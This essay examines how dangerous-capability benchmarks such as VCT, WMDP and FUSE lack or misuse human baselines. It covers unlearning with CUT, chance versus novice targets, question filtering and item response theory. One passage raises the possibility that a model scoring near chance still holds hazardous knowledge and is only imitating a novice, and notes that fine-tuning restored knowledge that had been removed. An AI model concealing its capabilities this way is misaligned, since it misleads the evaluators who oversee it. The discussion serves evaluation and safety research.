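A developer without a human baseline still needs something to compare its model with. If its model isn't among the most capable, it can show that a stronger model scores higher, though this brings back the risk of ratcheting. It can also ask experts which scores would worry them. In another made-up example, eight biosecurity experts use a Delphi process, in which people give their judgements, see the group's answers and revise over several rounds. They agree that a score between 45% and 65% would be moderately concerning and a score above 65% highly concerning. OpenAI did something broadly similar in practice when it surveyed fourteen experts for its Critical biology tests.

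Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM to compare three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three included a version of the VCT. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for the model's VCT results, but it was also the only one without a human baseline. The o3 and Gemini reports used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

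Each of these reports therefore left out something readers needed to judge whether the model's lead over the virologists was more than chance. Reporting was still uneven in 2026, when xAI published Grok 4.6's VCT score with no human score beside it.

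## How can a benchmark fail to fix a standard?

xAI could have printed a human score beside Grok 4.6's VCT result, because SecureBio had tested virologists when it built the VCT. Some other benchmarks come out without any human score, so a developer that uses them has nothing to print. One of these is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

### WMDP's missing comparison group

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives no score for experts, students or anyone else in its main text or appendices. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 four-option questions (2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry) at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information. This work made the answers more likely to be right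 and safe to publish, but it didn't measure how many of them a person would know.

Li and colleagues also compare models with random guessing, which would score 25%, and with GPT-4, which they describe as an upper bound on performance and which answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. The guessing score depends only on the number of answer options, and the upper bound depends on which model was strongest at the time. Neither shows what a person with that score could do.

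Like other evaluators, Li and colleagues treat a low score as reassuring and a high one as ambiguous. They suggest that a score above "a particular threshold" could trigger closer testing, but they don't propose a number.

The WMDP paper checks whether the public questions stand in for more dangerous ones, using 122 questions written for the biology part but withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models, tested before and after a procedure to remove hazardous knowledge, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, though four pairs of scores are limited evidence. The private questions have no human baseline either.

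Li and colleagues write that their questions on building a biological threat mostly cover knowledge a low-skilled person could readily get from ordinary online sources. A human baseline could have shown how much a model adds to what such a person could find alone. If a novice with a search engine would score 70% on these questions, a model that scored 75% would add very little.

Even the set of questions has changed. A later release has 3,668 questions, and Ho and Berg put its biology part at 1,273, which is 247 fewer than in the first version. The same model could therefore get different scores on the two versions.

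### What is a "novice-like" model?

Li and colleagues also built WMDP to test unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. They wanted to leave the model with a "novice-like level of hazardous knowledge", and their method, CUT, defines the novice with a sentence.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. CUT works on these in four steps:

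1. Give the original model the sentence "You are a novice at penetration testing" (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses), or the same sentence with another hazardous topic, and record the activations.
2. Do the same with "You are an expert at penetration testing", and subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. The result is a direction that leads from "expert" to "novice".
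3. Train the model on texts about hazardous subjects so that its activations move in that direction.
4. On ordinary Wikipedia text, penalise any change from the original activations, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

For hazardous text, the target in the third step is

target = original activations + *c* × (novice activations − expert activations)

Li and colleagues set *c* to 50. With *c* at 1, the shift would equal the difference between the two sentences, so CUT pushes the model fifty times that far. The word "novice" sets the direction of the shift, but the researchers chose its size. The method uses no data about what a real beginner knows.

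The table shows the percentage of questions that two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, answered correctly. The last two columns give scores on the general academic test on which untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Introductory virology | Whole academic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 57.0 |
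| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 56.6 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 69.0 |

CUT removed most of Zephyr's advantage over guessing on the biology questions and left its general score almost unchanged. But Zephyr's score on introductory virology fell to the level of guessing, even though introductory material isn't dangerous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes too much.

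#### Chance is below novice

The results that Li and colleagues count as success are close to chance, which is a different standard from novice level. Chance depends only on the number of answer options, so it is 25% with four and would be 10% with ten. Finding the novice level requires testing novices.

Most novices would probably score above chance. If someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, her score on four-option questions is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the crowdworkers who scored 34.5% on the academic test knew about 13% of the answers. The same formula puts Zephyr's share at about 54% on WMDP's biology questions before CUT and 6% afterwards. An adult who remembers some school biology and has read the news during a pandemic might well know more than 6% of those answers.

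A developer who wants a model to offer novices nothing new could therefore stop removing knowledge once the model scores as low as they do. If 200 adults without biological training scored 35% on the biology questions, or 45% with a search engine, Zephyr's 29.3% would be lower than necessary. Stopping earlier might have saved some of the introductory virology, but perhaps not much, because Li and colleagues attribute the loss partly to using Wikipedia text, with which the method could not separate the virology to keep from the rest.

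Chance does have advantages as a target. It is easy to calculate, nobody can dispute it, and a model that truly lacks the answers can't pass them on. A novice baseline would depend on who took part and what they could look up. For a developer who cares only about safety, aiming for a score below the novices' is a reasonable precaution, but students and researchers would lose a source of ordinary virology.

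A model that scores near chance might also still contain the knowledge and only be imitating a novice. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. But after they applied CUT to a related model, Mistral-7B, further training on cybersecurity text restored its score. They conclude that CUT doesn't make a model safe once anyone can download its weights.

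More recently, *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) used WMDP with another target, refusal. It leaves the model's knowledge in place and gives the model written rules about which requests to refuse. With these rules, Qwen3-14B refused 96% of the biology questions and about 3% of the questions on the general academic test. A perfect result would be to refuse every WMDP question, including any that a novice could answer by reading a web page.

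### An expert baseline from somewhere else

In April 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, compared with a baseline of 60% for human experts. It didn't identify the experts, and the 60% figure can't have come from the original WMDP paper, which has no human score.

In their chart of biology benchmarks, Ho and Berg credit the human baseline for WMDP's biology questions to a 2025 report by Dev and colleagues at RAND. They credit no human baseline for the chemistry questions. If the 60% comes from that report, it covers only biology, although AI Frontiers attached it to WMDP as a whole. Neither Ho and Berg nor AI Frontiers says which fields the experts worked in, how many there were, how long they had or what they could look up. A reader of either article therefore can't tell whether "expert" means a virologist who works on dangerous pathogens or any biologist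 with a doctorate.

The difference could be large, because the biology part covers several specialties. It has 345 questions on viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), 281 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous and 240 on other virology with possible military use. Other questions cover the history of biological weapons. A gene-therapy researcher might do very well on viral vectors and poorly on the history. The VCT's virologists answered questions in their own specialties, so their average would not be comparable with that of people who answered everything.

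#### What a later baseline changes

Adding the experts' score changes the meaning of published results. In 2024, Zephyr's 65.5% was a starting point for unlearning, well above guessing and well below GPT-4. Compared with the experts' 60%, the same score puts a small, freely available model ahead of human experts in hazardous biology, and Yi's 76.3% is further ahead still. The models' answers have not changed, and hardly anyone had treated Zephyr as the equal of a virologist before.

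One explanation is that the test rewards recall of published facts, and language models have memorized many of these. Li and colleagues warn that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Another explanation is that the experts were answering questions outside their fields. Without a description of the experts, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

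People who take a test later may also face different conditions. Because the biology part has shrunk since the first version, Zephyr and the experts may not have answered the same questions. The answers are also public, so if researchers let participants search the web, some may come across the answer key. If researchers forbid searching, the baseline comes from people without a tool that every attacker has. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose such differences between the human test and the model's.

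An expert baseline can't replace a novice baseline either. If experts score 60% and guessing earns 25%, novices presumably fall in between, but a novice score of 30% would lead to quite different decisions about how much knowledge a developer should remove than a score of 50%.

### Choosing questions by who fails them

Having people take the test from the start doesn't guarantee a sound standard. Test-makers often try out draft questions on non-experts and discard the ones those people get right. GPQA is a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions that its makers call "Google-proof", meaning a search engine shouldn't be enough to answer them. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPQA's expert validators scored 66.5% and 64.8%, each with a margin of 4 points. The VCT's makers used a web-search filter too.

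Filtering of this kind is a good way to find questions that need specialist knowledge, but it also widens the gap between expert and non-expert scores. If the test-makers reuse the answers from the filtering stage as a baseline, they will overstate that gap.

Suppose a test-maker gives 1,000 draft questions to three non-experts, who each have a 40% chance of getting any question right. The test-maker keeps a question only if at most one of the three gets it right, which leaves about 648. On those questions, the three non-experts average about 22%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Three new people with the same ability would average about 40% on the finished test.

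Selecting questions can also inflate the experts' score. If two experts each have a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, and the test-maker keeps only the questions both got right, they score 100% on the finished test. Two new experts with the same ability would score 65%. The published gap would be 78 points, while the real gap would be 25.

Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter removes many that are easy, and new non-experts would score between 22% and 40%. Test-makers can avoid the illusion by recruiting new people for the baseline. Even then, the gap applies only to the questions left after filtering. A non-expert who scores 10% on them may know far more than 10% of what the field requires, because the test-makers have already removed most of the questions she could answer.

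### Elimination and saturation

Multiple-choice questions make it hard to tell whether someone knew the answer or ruled out other options. One of WMDP's sample questions asks which of four mutations often appears in a stretch of poliovirus RNA when the virus grows in cell culture. That stretch doesn't code for protein, but one option uses the notation for a change in a protein. A student who knows some molecular biology can rule out that option without knowing anything about poliovirus, which raises her chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

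On a test with four options per question, someone who could always rule out two of them would score about 50% without knowing any of the answers. A score of 60% might come from a person who knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, or from one who knows 20% and can always narrow the rest to two options. The first person would be much more useful to an attacker, who has no list of options to choose from at the bench.

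Changing the format can also change how hard the same material is for a model. Ho and Berg point out that the VCT was easier for models both as ordinary multiple choice and as open-ended questions than in its usual all-or-nothing format.

A benchmark also stops being useful as a standard when scores approach the maximum, which researchers call saturation. If students average 93% on a 100-question test and specialists average 97%, a model that scores 96% has a standard error of about 2 points, so its result is compatible with either group's average. If the answer key has a few mistakes, the specialists may be losing points for correct answers. The test could still show that a person or model knows nothing about the subject, but it can't distinguish a good student from a specialist with twenty years of experience.

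Some developers use "saturated" to mean that a model has passed the expert baseline, as Anthropic's Claude 4 card did with the VCT. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was o3's 43.8%, far below the maximum. Once strong models pass the experts, the human baseline no longer separates them from one another, but their scores on the questions may still do so.

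An average can also hide progress on the questions that matter most. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every recent model answers correctly and 20 hard ones. If an older model gets 2 of the hard questions right and a newer model gets 12, the newer model has answered six times as many hard questions, but its overall score is only 92% compared with 82%.

In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to sort tasks from real benchmarks and found something like this. Many tasks no longer gave useful information about models, but a harder group still distinguished between them, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

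### A scale whose zero is the average of twelve models

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on a single scale. Answering a hard question raises a test-taker's estimated ability more than answering an easy one, and each estimate comes with a margin of error. Schools and psychologists have long used this method for people, and Jin and colleagues apply it to models in FUSE, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities. FUSE also tests how well models resist manipulation and how usable their harmful answers are.

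For each four-option question, FUSE assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The 0.25 allows for guessing. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 62.5%. If θ is far above *b*, it approaches 100%, and if θ is far below, it approaches 25%.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (*b*). Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero should be. Somebody has to choose, and they usually set zero at the average ability of whoever took the test.

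In FUSE, twelve commercial models took it. They came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, with releases spread over 41 months. Jin and colleagues first worked out each question's difficulty from *p*, the share of the twelve that answered it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

A question that ten models got right has a difficulty of −1.25, one that six got right has a difficulty of 0.69, and one that four got right has a difficulty of 2.08. Next, Jin and colleagues found the ability that best fitted each model's pattern of right and wrong answers, then shifted the scale so that the twelve abilities averaged zero.

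Zero on this scale therefore means average knowledge among these twelve models. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 has an ability of 1.21 and answered 79.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-3.5-Turbo has an ability of −4.09, even though it answered 44.0% correctly, 19 percentage points more than expected from guessing. No people took the knowledge test, so we can't tell whether a chemistry student would score above or below either model.

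The scale would move if the group of models changed. If Jin and colleagues replaced some of the weaker models with stronger ones, the number of models answering a question correctly might rise from six to ten, and the question's difficulty would fall from 0.69 to −1.25. An unchanged model's score would drop towards or below zero because the other models in the group were stronger. A regulator who required safeguards only for models above zero would therefore face the same ratcheting as one who compared each model with the last.

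The ranking is much more stable than the zero point. When Jin and colleagues recalculated the difficulties with each model left out in turn, the order barely changed. They warn that ability estimates from different versions of the question bank are not directly comparable, and they plan to keep some questions in every version to link later scores to earlier ones. So far they have tested this linking only on simulated data. It would keep the zero point fixed, but that point would still be based on twelve models from one period.

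#### What the questions cover

The content of the question bank adds to the problem. Jin and colleagues class only 304 of its 3,773 questions as specific to a hazard, and 265 of those are in chemistry. The other 3,469 cover ordinary science, and some come from GPQA and a Chinese college-entrance exam. They argue that an untrained attacker lacks this ordinary science. They also found that ranking the models on the 304 questions alone gives a similar order, though most models scored a few points lower and DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly replaced GPT-5.5 at the top.

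FUSE assumes a user with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. Such a person may already be able to answer many questions from a college-entrance exam. The mathematics behind the scale also works for human test-takers, so if Jin and colleagues gave the question bank to a few hundred such people, they could place the group's average on the scale and measure how far each model is above it. They could do the same with chemists and microbiologists, or with a sample of the wider population.

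### How common is a missing human score?

WMDP and FUSE are not unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, focusing on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Only 32.4% of the articles compared their results with a human baseline.

A similar share, 31.2%, compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed the articles. When two of them reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages are therefore less reliable than their decimals suggest.

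The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and many of them don't need a human baseline. A test of whether a model can write a correct database query can be judged by whether the query returns the right records. Lacking a human baseline is a more serious problem for a test of hazardous knowledge, because its score is supposed to show what the model could add to a person's abilities, and the test has no built-in criterion for judging that.

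### Tracking change without a human standard

The best defence of a benchmark like WMDP is that it can measure change. Zephyr answered the same 1,520 biology questions before and after unlearning with CUT, and its score fell by 36 points, too large a fall to be explained by chance. Comparing unlearning methods in this way is one of the two purposes Li and colleagues built WMDP for, and it requires only a fixed set of questions, not a human score.

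The same is true of comparisons between models. Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that lets people easily compare numbers over time and between companies. SecureBio's public dashboard uses them this way, with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. Jin and colleagues found that knowledge rose within every family of models they tested, a result that doesn't depend on where they set zero on their scale.

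Rising benchmark scores can't show when a model becomes dangerous. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that models are improving markedly on biological benchmarks, but that it remains unclear what this means for actual risk. A rise from 40% to 50% might take a model past the point where it becomes useful to an attacker, or both scores might be well below that point.

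But a trend in scores can show when to look more closely. If a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on the same questions, its developer has a reason to run a slower and more expensive test with people. A false alarm would waste some money and a few weeks of testers' time, so the developer can set a low threshold for running that test, even without knowing how a virologist or a novice would have scored.
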